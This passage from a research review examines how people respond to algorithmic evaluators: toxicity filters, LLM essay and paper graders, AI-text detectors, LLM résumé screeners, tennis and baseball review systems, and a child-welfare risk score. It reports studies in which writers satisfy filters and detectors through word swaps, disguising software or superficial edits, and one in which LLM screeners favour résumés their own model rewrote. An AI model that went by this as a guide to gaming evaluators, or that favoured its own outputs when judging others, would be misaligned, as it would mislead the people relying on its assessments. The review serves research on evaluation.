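For example, suppose that misreading keeps out 30 qualified people and 20 unqualified ones. If the institution gains 1 point for each qualified person it accepts and loses 1 for each unqualified one, it misses out on 30 points and avoids losing 20, so it is 10 points worse off. If it instead loses 2 points for each unqualified person, as a lender might when borrowers default, it avoids losing 40 and is 10 points better off.

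This condition applies when an institution sets its rule assuming that everyone reads it correctly. An institution that knows how people misread its rule can choose a different one and do at least as well as it would by keeping the old one. But Ebrahimi and colleagues give an example in which even this institution would do better if people read the weights correctly. They would then be better at gaming the rule, and more of the qualified ones would reach the threshold.

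The Kenyan results don't contradict this. People there responded more accurately when they could see the rule, and the standard rule made larger errors as a result. But the app paid people for each extra point of score instead of accepting or rejecting them, so nobody qualified could narrowly miss a threshold. A site that accepts or rejects comments has more to gain from helping good writers understand its rule, though this would help bad writers too.

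### Catching a visible model's mistakes

Publishing a rule might also help people who have to check its decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Its predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in people's answers came from what they could see of the model.

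People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output better. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and seeing the weights made them less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect information overload. Someone working out how the model reached a price may pay less attention to whether the price makes sense for that apartment.

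In the later house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, participants saw explanations of individual predictions but never the whole model, so the experiment does not test whether visible weights still distract people from errors.

When the filter rejects a writer's comment, she has a stronger reason than these participants to look for a mistake, and she knows her own comment well. She might use the published weights to show that the filter penalised a harmless word. A reviewer who checks hundreds of other people's comments has less time for each, and may do better to judge each comment before looking at the weights.

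## Does work that satisfies the evaluator get better?

Verdicts, explanations and published weights can all help the writer at (5, 5) raise her score. Her comments get better only if the easiest way to raise the score also raises their true quality. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a designer can make that so.

In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The designer cannot observe the effort, only features of the result. Each feature depends on the effort behind it:

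Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …),

where xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, αⱼᵢ is how much that action contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The designer then chooses a rule that turns the features into a score, and the person spends her effort in whatever way makes the score highest.

Suppose the writer has an hour to revise a rejected comment. She can rethink her reply to the other person or swap out words that look rude. The filter measures only how acceptable the wording looks. An hour of rethinking raises that measure by 2 points, and an hour of swapping raises it by 3. She will swap words however much weight the measure has, because swapping raises it more in the same time.

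Now suppose the site also asks a few readers whether each comment treats the other person fairly. Rethinking raises this second feature by 2 points an hour, and swapping words doesn't change it. If both features have a weight of 1, an hour of rethinking adds 4 points to her score and an hour of swapping adds 3, so she rethinks. But if wording has a weight of 0.8 and fairness 0.2, rethinking adds 2 points and swapping adds 2.4, so she swaps words instead. The second feature makes a good rule possible, but the designer still has to choose the right weights.

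Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this. For an action j that the designer wants to encourage, they look for the smallest total effort, on any mix of actions, that does at least as much for every feature as one unit of j:

κⱼ = min Σₖ yₖ, subject to Σₖ αₖᵢ yₖ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i.

If κⱼ is less than 1, people can improve the same features at least as much with less effort by doing something other than j, so no scoring rule will get them to put effort into j. This holds for every rule that never lowers a score because a feature improved. If κⱼ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features will get people to put all their effort into j. In the example, κ for rethinking is 2/3 when the filter measures only wording, and 1 once readers also judge fairness. When κ is below 1, a more sophisticated formula that uses the same features therefore won't help, and the designer needs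 to measure something else.

A designer can get people to take the action she wants even when it isn't the best way to raise any single feature. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to a student's test, an hour of copying adds 3 to her homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. She would need 80 minutes of cheating and copying to match an hour of studying, so a teacher can get her to study by weighting the two marks properly. If studying added only 1 point to each, cheating and copying would match it in 40 minutes, and no weighting would get her to study.

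The theory assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly, which the Kenyan and college-application experiments give good reason to doubt. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who don't fully know the classifier or which actions affect which features. Still, the original version usefully predicts that people will change words if a filter mostly reacts to individual words and changing them is easy.

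### Editing with the filter in view

Wright, Shaikh and colleagues tested something close to this in *RECAST* (2021). They trained a toxicity filter on 312,735 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that Jigsaw had released for a competition. The filter, built on Google's 2018 language model BERT, was accurate on ordinary comments. Given one toxic and one harmless comment, a model of this kind scored the toxic one higher about 98% of the time.

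RECAST is an editing tool built around the filter. It shows a toxicity score from 0 to 100 that changes as the user types, and underlines words more heavily the higher their attention weight in the model. It also offers replacements for some words, but only replacements that lower the model's toxicity score for the whole comment. The user can accept one with a click.

Fifty people recruited online each edited four toxic comments in a plain text editor, then watched a video about the tool RECAST and edited four more using the tool. The comments came from Wikipedia and from replies that Twitter had hidden behind a warning. Another 1,458 people compared pairs of edits of the same comment, one made with RECAST and one without, not knowing which was which. They rated how toxic each version was and how well it kept the original meaning.

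The filter still flagged 9.9% of the edits made without the tool, but only 2.4% of those made with it. Human raters, however, found the edits made with the tool more toxic on average. Differences in how often the edits preserved the original meaning don't explain this, since raters thought both kinds did so 60% of the time.

The tool also seems to have kept people close to the original comment. When people used it, more toxic originals tended to stay more toxic after editing, though the correlation was weak (0.15) and the evidence for it marginal. Unaided edits showed no such correlation. Wright and colleagues note as a benefit that people using the tool less often made a mild comment worse. But they also less often made a very toxic comment much better. One would expect this pattern if they were replacing words one at a time instead of rewriting the comment.

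These people were asked to make the comments less toxic, and 70% agreed that the tool helped them do it. They were not trying to deceive anybody. The score they saw changed with every edit and indicated that they were succeeding.

Everybody edited without the tool first, so tiredness or boredom may have made the aided edits worse, although practice should have made them better. Fatigue can't easily explain why the filter flagged fewer of the aided edits, but the experiment can't rule it out as part of the reason the raters liked them less. The large number of raters also makes the comparison look more precise than it is, because 50 people making four edits each produced only about 200 edits of each kind.

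The participants were also editing other people's comments, with nothing at stake. Someone revising her own rejected comment would know what she had meant and might find a kinder way to say it, or she might want to keep the insult and get it past the filter. The experiment doesn't show which is more common.

A more serious limitation is that RECAST suggested edits as well as showing people the score, and it chose those edits by their effect on the score. The experiment therefore shows how people revise with a tool for getting past the filter, and people who see only verdicts might revise differently. However, companies build such tools, and writers can ask a chatbot for the same kind of help.

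Finally, models newer than BERT are much better at interpreting sentences, so swapping single words should change their scores less. This would narrow the gap that Wright and colleagues found, but not necessarily close it. Their filter had trouble only with comments that people had edited to satisfy it, and was already accurate on the rest.

Some participants discovered the filter's faults. One typed an affectionate sentence about taking a bullet for a friend, which scored 100% toxic because it included a swear word, while a polite sentence hoping that somebody would not wake up tomorrow scored 2%. Others noticed that the filter flagged slang, or that it reacted to particular words rather than the overall sentiment. Overall, 80% of participants agreed that the tool helped them understand how the filter labelled comments. The same people could learn what was wrong with the filter and, in the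 same session, write comments that satisfied it but not the human raters.

### When a language model grades the essay

In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), 48 students revised short argumentative essays that started at about 60 points out of 100, and GPT-4.1 scored each draft. One group saw an overall score and a general comment. Another saw a rubric (a table of criteria with a description of each level of performance) and the essay's score on each criterion. The third group used the iRULER tool, which also explained why the essay had received one level and not another, and suggested edits for reaching a higher one.

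Average rubric scores rose by 16.2 points with the general comment, 23.8 with the plain rubric and 30.8 with iRULER, although the last two gains did not differ significantly. The same model suggested the edits and awarded the points, so the gains alone are weak evidence that the essays got better.

Bai and colleagues therefore asked two experienced English tutors to rate 96 of the 192 revised essays without knowing what feedback the writers had received. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count most heavily. The tutors agreed with the model's rubric score at 0.88, whereas the model had earlier agreed with expert scores at 0.68 on 640 essays from an existing collection. The two figures involve different raters and essays, but these results show no sign of the kind of split that Wright and colleagues found.

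This is encouraging, though it isn't the same test. Each participant revised two essays with AI feedback and two without any, and the tutors scored a sample drawn from all of these essays. Bai and colleagues report the overall agreement but not the tutors' average scores for each kind of feedback. GPT-4.1 probably didn't greatly overrate the essays revised with its help, since that should have lowered the agreement, but a smaller error could have gone unnoticed. Agreement was also weaker on content (0.53) than on language use (0.73), and one participant complained that the suggestions made the text longer without adding content.

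Much of the reason essays fared better than comments is probably that GPT-4.1 is a far more capable reader than BERT. The rubric may also have helped in the way Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory suggests, since it had separate scores for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, and a thorough revision can raise all four. The tutors agreed less with the model when it gave a single score without the rubric (0.76), but they were using the rubric themselves, so some of that difference just reflects shared criteria.

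The essays may also have improved without participants becoming better writers, because participants could accept the model's edits with a click. Everyone revised one essay without AI before the main task and another after it. On the rubric score, the iRULER group's unaided revisions gained 9.7 points more the second time than the first, compared with 6.3 for the plain rubric group and 4.2 for the general comment group. Only GPT-4.1 scored these revisions, so participants may have become better writers or better at anticipating its scoring.

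Feedback that is hard to act on can discourage people from improving their work. Some participants who saw only the overall score and comment said the score barely changed when they revised, and one said this made them want to give up. Quality can also suffer before any feedback arrives. The captioners studied by Almog and colleagues wrote worse captions, at equal length, when they expected an AI grader.

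Improvement is harder to judge in scientific papers. On AiraXiv, a publishing platform where AI reviewers comment on submissions, resubmitted papers generally got higher AI scores than the first versions. *AiraXiv* (2026) suggests that authors used the feedback to refine their work. The scores carry some information about quality, since they correlate with human experts' decisions to accept or reject (0.43). But *Review Arcade* (2026) found that automated rewriting, limited to superficial edits, raised a language model's overall score for 36% of papers. A higher score on resubmission could therefore come from better research or just from changes in presentation.

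A machine made the edits in *Review Arcade*, so they show what authors could gain, not what they do. Gaming was also not always easy. A simpler editing instruction, based on one from an earlier study, had no significant effect. Even permission to invent evidence did not significantly raise scores across the whole collection, though it raised them somewhat among rejected papers.

### Writing for an AI detector

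AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and many universities use them to look for cheating. They are meant to measure authorship, not merit, so a student who was going to submit a chatbot's essay can improve, in this sense, by writing her own. But if a student rewords an essay she already wrote herself to avoid a false accusation, she improves nothing the detector is meant to measure, just as the man does when he deletes "I am gay" from his comment.

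There is little evidence on how people write when they expect an AI detector to check their text. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available. Twelve read a notice that a detection tool would analyse their submission. The notice had no visible effect on how they worked. Both groups mostly submitted text that matched the chatbot's answers word for word. The average overlap was 0.95 out of 1 for those who had been warned and 0.98 for the others. The two groups' texts did not differ on any feature Tabach measured.

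Yet when 251 judges were shown pairs of these texts and asked which one a human had written, they picked the warned writer's text 54.1% of the time. Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something the measurements didn't capture. It's at least as likely that one or two of the warned writers happened to have a more natural style. The statistical test treats the judges' 1,999 comparisons as independent, but they all involved the same 41 texts.

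Being detected also carried no penalty, and the writers did not know what a detector looks for. Tabach contrasts this with plagiarism software, which students know how to satisfy because they only have to stop copying. At one medical school, plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% across successive classes after the school introduced such software and penalties. At the University of Botswana, a warning about the software cut plagiarism from 20.5% to 16.2%.

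Honest writers who try to satisfy an AI detector have no consistent guide to what will pass. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers of English, before and after professional editors had corrected them. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT existed, one detector flagged almost none of the originals as machine-written and another flagged all of them. Editing lowered the share that MAGE flagged from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25.2% to 31.6%.

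The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the company whose editing service supplied the manuscripts. But the main result is hard to dispute, because the same person wrote both versions of each paper and a human made the corrections. A researcher who pays for clearer English may be less likely to be accused at one journal and more likely at another, and she can't tell which without knowing which detector each journal uses.

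AI help has a more consistent effect. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After a language model refined those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. Karr and colleagues treat this refinement as a stand-in for editing that many universities allow, but their instructions let the model rewrite the prose freely, so correcting only the grammar would probably trigger fewer flags.

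They also found that fewer than 4% of abstracts were still flagged after software for disguising machine-written text had rewritten them. A student who openly uses AI to polish her own ideas may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has a machine write everything and then disguises it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the detector measures one feature, and disguising text is an easier way to satisfy it than writing. Stricter thresholds would not change this, but measuring a second feature might. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work. Students who write their own essays produce most of this evidence anyway, and faking it takes effort.

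### Applying to a language-model screener

Job applicants have more to lose than the participants in most of these experiments, and many already write for a machine. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes people who ran job advertisements through word-cloud software and put the most prominent terms into their résumés and cover letters. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), nine interviewees and 41 Reddit users described deliberately using certain keywords in AI-conducted interviews. One applicant said that such interviews were "less about being honest and more about hitting the right phrases". None of these applicants knew the criteria, so their beliefs about what works are folk theories like those freelancers have.

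Wording affects language-model screeners even when qualifications stay the same. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested six model set-ups on versions of the same résumé that differed in wording, structure and polish but contained the same evidence of competence. The decisions were not stable across versions. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman and Shen, 2026) used pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified, and found that many models could not consistently pick that candidate. If polish can change the decision and better qualifications don't reliably do so, applicants have more reason to spend an evening rewriting their résumés than a month taking a course.

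A chatbot makes the rewriting easier still, and it may help most if the employer uses the same model. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. When the models screened the résumés, most strongly favoured their own versions over the human ones. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the screener's own model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Telling the model to ignore a résumé's origin, or combining its vote with those of other models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

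The advantage is smaller when everyone uses AI and the screener has more information. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them from 1 to 10. When screeners saw only the letter, candidates using the most favoured writing model scored 0.45 points above the average. When screeners also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. By comparison, screeners who saw only CVs scored strong candidates 2.25 points higher than moderate ones. In the worst combination of writing tools and screener, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of their writing tool.

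An applicant would find it hard to exploit this. Letters by GPT-4o-mini gained 0.44 points when screeners were given only the letter, but lost 0.05 when they were also given the CV. Applicants rarely know which model an employer uses or what it is given. The effect on people who can't pay is more predictable, since the two small models that run free on a laptop did worst in both conditions. Pagan and colleagues trace most of the preferences to style, including how readable a letter is and how closely it matches the job advertisement. So the applicants with the word clouds were right that screeners react to such things, though they could only guess how.

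Rewriting an application doesn't make the applicant better at the job, so a higher score gained this way is gaming by the causal definition. But the higher score isn't always misleading. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025), a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, found that people who received writing help were 8% more likely to get a job. A summary by CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, *Algorithmic writing assistance on résumés increases hires*, reports no evidence that the help led employers to hire less qualified people. A clearer résumé may make it easier for employers to see what an applicant can do.

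That experiment compared people who got help with people who didn't, and the result may change once everyone has help. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers used to pay considerably more for workers who had tailored their applications to the job. Tailoring an application took effort, and able workers were more likely to do it. After language models arrived, employers stopped paying extra. In a simulation where employers can no longer learn anything about ability from written applications, they hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

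The two results fit together if writing help both makes an applicant's real strengths easier to see and removes the evidence that the effort of writing used to provide. The first effect benefits employers, but the second does more harm as more applicants use the help. Human employers seem to adjust. After one platform introduced an AI tool for cover letters, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that employers gave less weight to how well a letter was tailored, and that those who had hired on the platform before the tool arrived probably adjusted most. A language-model screener with fixed instructions will keep scoring well-matched letters highly until somebody notices that the match no longer means much and changes the screener.

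## How do human judges change when a machine can overrule them?

Machines now check many of the judgments made by umpires, moderators and child-welfare screeners. A judge who expects such a check may look more carefully. She may also become more willing to make one kind of mistake to avoid another, which would change her decisions without making her any better at telling cases apart.

The best evidence comes from tennis and baseball, where cameras now settle disputed calls. The cameras measure something the rules define, such as whether a ball touched the line, so they are not opaque learned evaluators. The two sports are still useful here because the cameras record the correct answer for every call, including undisputed ones. No such record exists for rude comments, essays or reports of child neglect.

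### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates the two responses. Sensitivity is how well a judge can tell two possibilities apart. The criterion is how much evidence she requires before giving one answer rather than the other.

Suppose we score a line judge's impression of each close ball on a scale. Her impressions average 0 for balls that landed just out and 2 for balls that landed just in, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, here two standard deviations. She calls a ball "in" when her impression is above her criterion. With the criterion at 1, halfway between the averages, she wrongly calls 15.9% of the out balls "in" and 15.9% of the in balls "out".

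If she lowers her criterion by 0.3, to 0.7, her mistaken "out" calls fall to 9.7% of the in balls, while her mistaken "in" calls rise to 24.2% of the out balls. When both kinds of ball are equally common, her overall error rate rises from 15.9% to 16.9%, a change that would be hard to notice from her accuracy alone. If her sensitivity increased instead, so that the averages were 2.4 standard deviations apart, and she kept her criterion halfway between them, both error rates would fall to 11.5%.

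Lowering the criterion can be perfectly sensible. With equally common balls, the criterion t that costs her least satisfies

e^(2t − 2) = (cost of a mistaken "in") / (cost of a mistaken "out").

The left side is how many times more likely an impression of exactly t is to come from a ball that was in than from one that was out. The best criterion is t = 1 for a judge who minds both mistakes equally, and t = 0.7 for one who minds a mistaken "out" call about 1.8 times as much as a mistaken "in" call. A machine that checks a judge's calls can therefore change them just by making one mistake more painful than the other.

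### Tennis officials and Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis introduced Hawk-Eye review in 2006. Officials still call each ball, but a player who disagrees can challenge the call. Hawk-Eye then uses its cameras to reconstruct where the ball landed, and a large screen shows the result to the whole stadium. If the reconstruction contradicts the call, it overturns it. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only when they are wrong. Hawk-Eye reports an average error of 3.6 mm, for a ball 67 mm wide.

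Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied 698 men's tennis matches, 109 without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. Some tournaments had used Hawk-Eye to record where balls landed before players could challenge calls, so this data exists for matches both before and after review was introduced. The researchers inferred the officials' original calls from challenge records and from what happened next in the point. For example, if a player hit a ball out and still won the point, the officials must have treated the ball as in.

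Without review, officials mistakenly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that share was 8.6 percentage points higher, while the share of balls up to 20 mm inside the line mistakenly called "out" was 4.1 points lower. The 4.1-point difference could easily be chance, and the evidence for the 8.6-point difference is borderline. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger, because the change in the error rate just outside the line exceeds the average change in the two 20 mm bands just inside it by 14.5 points, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

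Overall accuracy did not clearly change. For balls within 100 mm of the line, officials' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, with a standard error of 0.8. The study therefore gives no sign that officials took less care because a machine would catch their mistakes. But on serves within 20 mm of the line, the hardest calls, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%.

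Almog and colleagues point to the aftermath of a reversal as a reason officials would lean towards "in". When Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called "in" was out, the rally is normally over and the challenger wins the point. When it shows that a ball called "out" was in, the call has already stopped a rally that should have continued. The chair umpire then has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which invites another argument in front of the crowd.

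They moved towards mistaken "in" calls even though players' challenges corrected 33.8% of those and only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls, so officials weren't simply trying to be reversed as seldom as possible. Within a match, officials called more close balls "in" after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call and fewer after it overturned an "in" call. The reaction to an overturned "out" call was larger by 8.9 points per reversal. Officials adjusted more after either kind of reversal than after a failed challenge to the same kind of call, although the evidence is weaker for overturned "in" calls.

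There is a less dramatic explanation, which is that officials learned they had been calling too many balls "out". The numbers of mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line fit it rather well:

| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls |
|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| With review, before corrections | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| With review, after corrections | 4.10 | 4.92 |

Before review was introduced, officials wrongly called balls "out" much more often than they wrongly called them "in". With review, the two errors were almost equally common. Officials correcting an old bias would have shifted their calls in the same direction as officials who dreaded an argument over a replay. Those correcting a bias might also have reacted more strongly to overturned "out" calls. Almog and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the possible causes.

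Tournaments also did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random. Nearly all the matches without review were played earlier, and a larger share of them were at top-tier events. When the researchers compared only events that appear in both periods, the gap shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. However, a leading tennis official told them that the pool of umpires, their training and their assessment had not substantially changed, and that nobody had told umpires to call more balls "in". Review probably caused much of the shift, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

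### When the shift makes review worth less

A tournament deciding whether to buy such a system might estimate how many of its officials' current mistakes the system would correct. By that estimate, 3.71 mistaken "in" calls and 6.49 mistaken "out" calls per 100 would remain uncorrected for the officials in the table. Because the officials changed, more "in" mistakes (4.10) and fewer "out" mistakes (4.92) remained than estimated.

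Let w_in and w_out be what each uncorrected mistake costs the tournament, and suppose that correcting a mistake costs nothing. The officials' response then changes the value of review, per 100 close calls, by

1.57 w_out − 0.39 w_in.

If a mistaken "in" call and a mistaken "out" call are equally bad, the benefit of review is about 32% larger than the simple calculation gives. If a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad, the benefit is smaller than that calculation gives, even though fewer mistakes remain.

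Almog and colleagues illustrate this with a system costing $50,000 for a week on one court, where there would be about 625 close calls. A tournament that loses $4,000 from each mistaken "in" call and $400 from each mistaken "out" call would buy the system if it assumed that its officials would make calls as before, but not if it allowed for their response. A ratio of ten to one is far-fetched in tennis, but a clinic could well regard a missed tumour as ten times worse than a false alarm. Before letting a machine overrule its doctors, the clinic would need to know which of the two mistakes they will try harder to avoid.

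### Baseball umpires and a new strike zone

Major League Baseball introduced a challenge system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and the Automated Ball-Strike system upholds or overturns it. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those it wins.

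Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026, along with 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season, of which 53.6% succeeded. They modelled the probability of a strike call near an edge of the zone as

1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ)),

before adjusting for things such as the umpire and the count of balls and strikes. Here d is how many inches inside a fixed reference edge the pitch passed, α is how far outside that edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and σ is how gradually the calls change from balls to strikes. So α describes the criterion, and a smaller σ means greater sensitivity. If σ is one inch, moving a pitch from one inch outside the umpire's boundary to one inch inside it raises the chance of a strike call from 27% to 73%.

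In 2026 the edge of the strike zone that umpires called was closer to the machine's zone than the trend from 2015 to 2025 predicted. The bottom and both sides had moved inwards, while the top stayed within the predicted range. Umpires' calls near the edge were about as consistent as the earlier trend predicted.

On the most common type of fastball, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of pitches just outside the zone, down from an average of 41.9% in the earlier seasons. They called balls on about 15% of those just inside the zone in both periods. On changeups, a slower pitch, this second mistake rose from 13.3% to 18.1%, as one would expect when a boundary moves inwards. However, Lee and colleagues measured all these errors against the 2026 zone, so some of the earlier calls they counted as errors may have been correct under the rules of the time.

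Umpires seem to have favoured star players less in 2026. Before then, batters who had often been All-Stars generally got a smaller strike zone, which helps them, and star pitchers tended to get a larger one. These differences narrowed in 2026, most clearly for batters. But umpires still adjusted the zone to the count, calling the largest zone when the batter was one ball from a walk with no strikes, and the smallest when he was one strike from being out with no balls.

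Lee and colleagues compared an umpire's calls after a successful challenge with calls after a failed one. When the machine had ruled that the umpire's zone was too tight, the boundary at that edge moved outwards for the rest of the game. When it had ruled that the zone was too wide, the boundary seemed to move inwards, but this could have been chance. Neither change was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a smaller lasting effect.

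The corrections were also a skewed sample of the umpires' mistakes. The batting side challenged only about 19% to 30% of calls that were wrong by one to three inches, and the fielding side about 31% to 65%. The fielding side wants strikes, so umpires were more likely to hear about a strike they had missed than about one they had wrongly called. An umpire who tried to learn the zone only from these verdicts could misjudge which mistake she makes more often.

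If the effects of single corrections fade and the corrections are so skewed, they probably don't explain why the boundary moved across the whole season. One obvious possible explanation is that the league redefined the zone that same year. According to Baseball Savant (2026), the league's statistics site, its zone used to be at the front of home plate and depend on the batter's stance. It is now at the midpoint of the plate and depends on the batter's height.

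To keep this change from distorting their measurements, Lee and colleagues calculated where each earlier pitch had crossed the midpoint of the plate, measured all twelve seasons against the same fixed zone, and adjusted for the distance between that zone and the official one in force. Without these steps, the new definition of the zone could have been mistaken for a change in how umpires called pitches. Lee and colleagues still couldn't separate the effect of the new zone from the effect of the threat of review, because both began on the same day for every umpire.

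The league had also changed how it graded umpires. CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires* (2025) reports that graders had for two decades allowed umpires two inches of leeway on either side of the zone's edges. A new agreement with the umpires' union reduced this leeway, and called strikes at the edges became rarer in the first month of 2025. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* adds that umpires reached a record accuracy of 92.83% that year. Umpires had therefore begun to call a smaller zone before any player could challenge them, apparently because their employer graded them more strictly.

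Lee and colleagues based their forecast on a straight line through eleven seasons, each weighted equally. If stricter grading caused the strike zone to shrink suddenly in 2025, the line would predict too large a zone for 2026, and part of the apparent effect of the 2026 changes would be due to the grading. The study is still good evidence that umpires can move their criterion towards a machine's without becoming more sensitive, but it is much weaker evidence that the threat of being overruled made them do it.

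Simple accuracy figures won't settle the question either. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, a notice from the umpire-rating site UmpScorecards, explains that the site now judges calls against the machine's strike zone without its former tolerance for close pitches. That change alone adds about 1.5 mistakes per 100 pitches, so umpires could appear to get worse without calling pitches any differently.

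### Child-welfare screeners and a risk score

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls that allege abuse or neglect and recommend whether to investigate the family. They have no camera footage to show whether their recommendations were right. Since 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a learned model that uses hundreds of features from public records. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

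The tool cannot overrule anybody outright. A score of 18 or more normally makes an investigation mandatory, but a supervisor can override this by explaining why in writing. The county's human services department, in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), describes the score as guidance and leaves the decision to screeners and supervisors. The tool formally scores families, but it also becomes an evaluator of staff once managers count how often staff depart from it.

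Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors at a county child welfare agency. The county had published details of its model online but deliberately told its staff very little, because it worried that they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. After years of daily use, most participants knew very little about how the model worked, and one screener asked the interviewer which features it used.

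Screeners worked out what they could about the tool by trial and error, much as the freelancers and warehouse workers did. They researched a family, bet informally on the score and then ran the tool to see who was right. Some staff calculated a score with a relative left out of the report, then recalculated it with the relative included. They also discussed surprising scores across their open office. Their predictions were often accurate.

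Researchers can seldom check folk theories against the real rule, but Kawakami and colleagues could compare the staff's theories with the published model. The staff were right that earlier reports about a family raise the score and that younger children count for more than teenagers. They also thought a report that names more people gets a higher score. That is true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children has a negative weight. Some believed the type of allegation made no difference, although the model had included it since 2018. One of them was surprised to see a score rise after new allegations were added. A supervisor once saw a score change from 14 to 7 for no visible reason.

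Secrecy does not seem to have stopped staff from trying to steer the score, as the county had feared. One participant, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, held back when entering allegations they thought might raise it unfairly, in order to protect the family. The lack of information also made staff distrust the tool, and several said they would make better use of it if they knew what the score was based on.

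Staff who distrusted the tool still felt pressure to follow it. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory investigations. Nobody knew of an official limit, but several people felt that they had overridden the tool too often in some months. Some admitted that they sometimes accepted a score against their own judgment. A supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Overriding also required extra writing. Staff who used the form to report a mistaken score said they mostly received explanations of why the score was right.

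People may not notice how much a tool that can overrule them affects their judgment. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener, who had intended not to recommend an investigation, recommend one after seeing a high score. The score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory. Staff also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. They attributed this to getting used to it and giving up on their feedback, but a lasting change in their own standard would look the same from outside.

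In signal detection terms, this pressure lowers the criterion for investigating a family with a high score. The interviews don't show whether it also made decisions worse. Investigating too few families leaves some children suffering harm that the agency never hears about, while investigating too many burdens parents and caseworkers. Staff also seem to have kept some independence. They overrode the tool when it gave a high score partly because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Kawakami and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of the county's records in which staff reliably caught erroneous scores.

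The pressure makes a low override rate hard for the county to interpret. It could mean that the scores are good, or equally that staff dread the monthly meeting or dislike filling in the form.

Risk scores don't have this effect everywhere. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the tool relied too much on a family's past and took no account of context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. These criticisms may often be fair, but a caseworker who uses them to dismiss every conflicting score will also dismiss the accurate ones.

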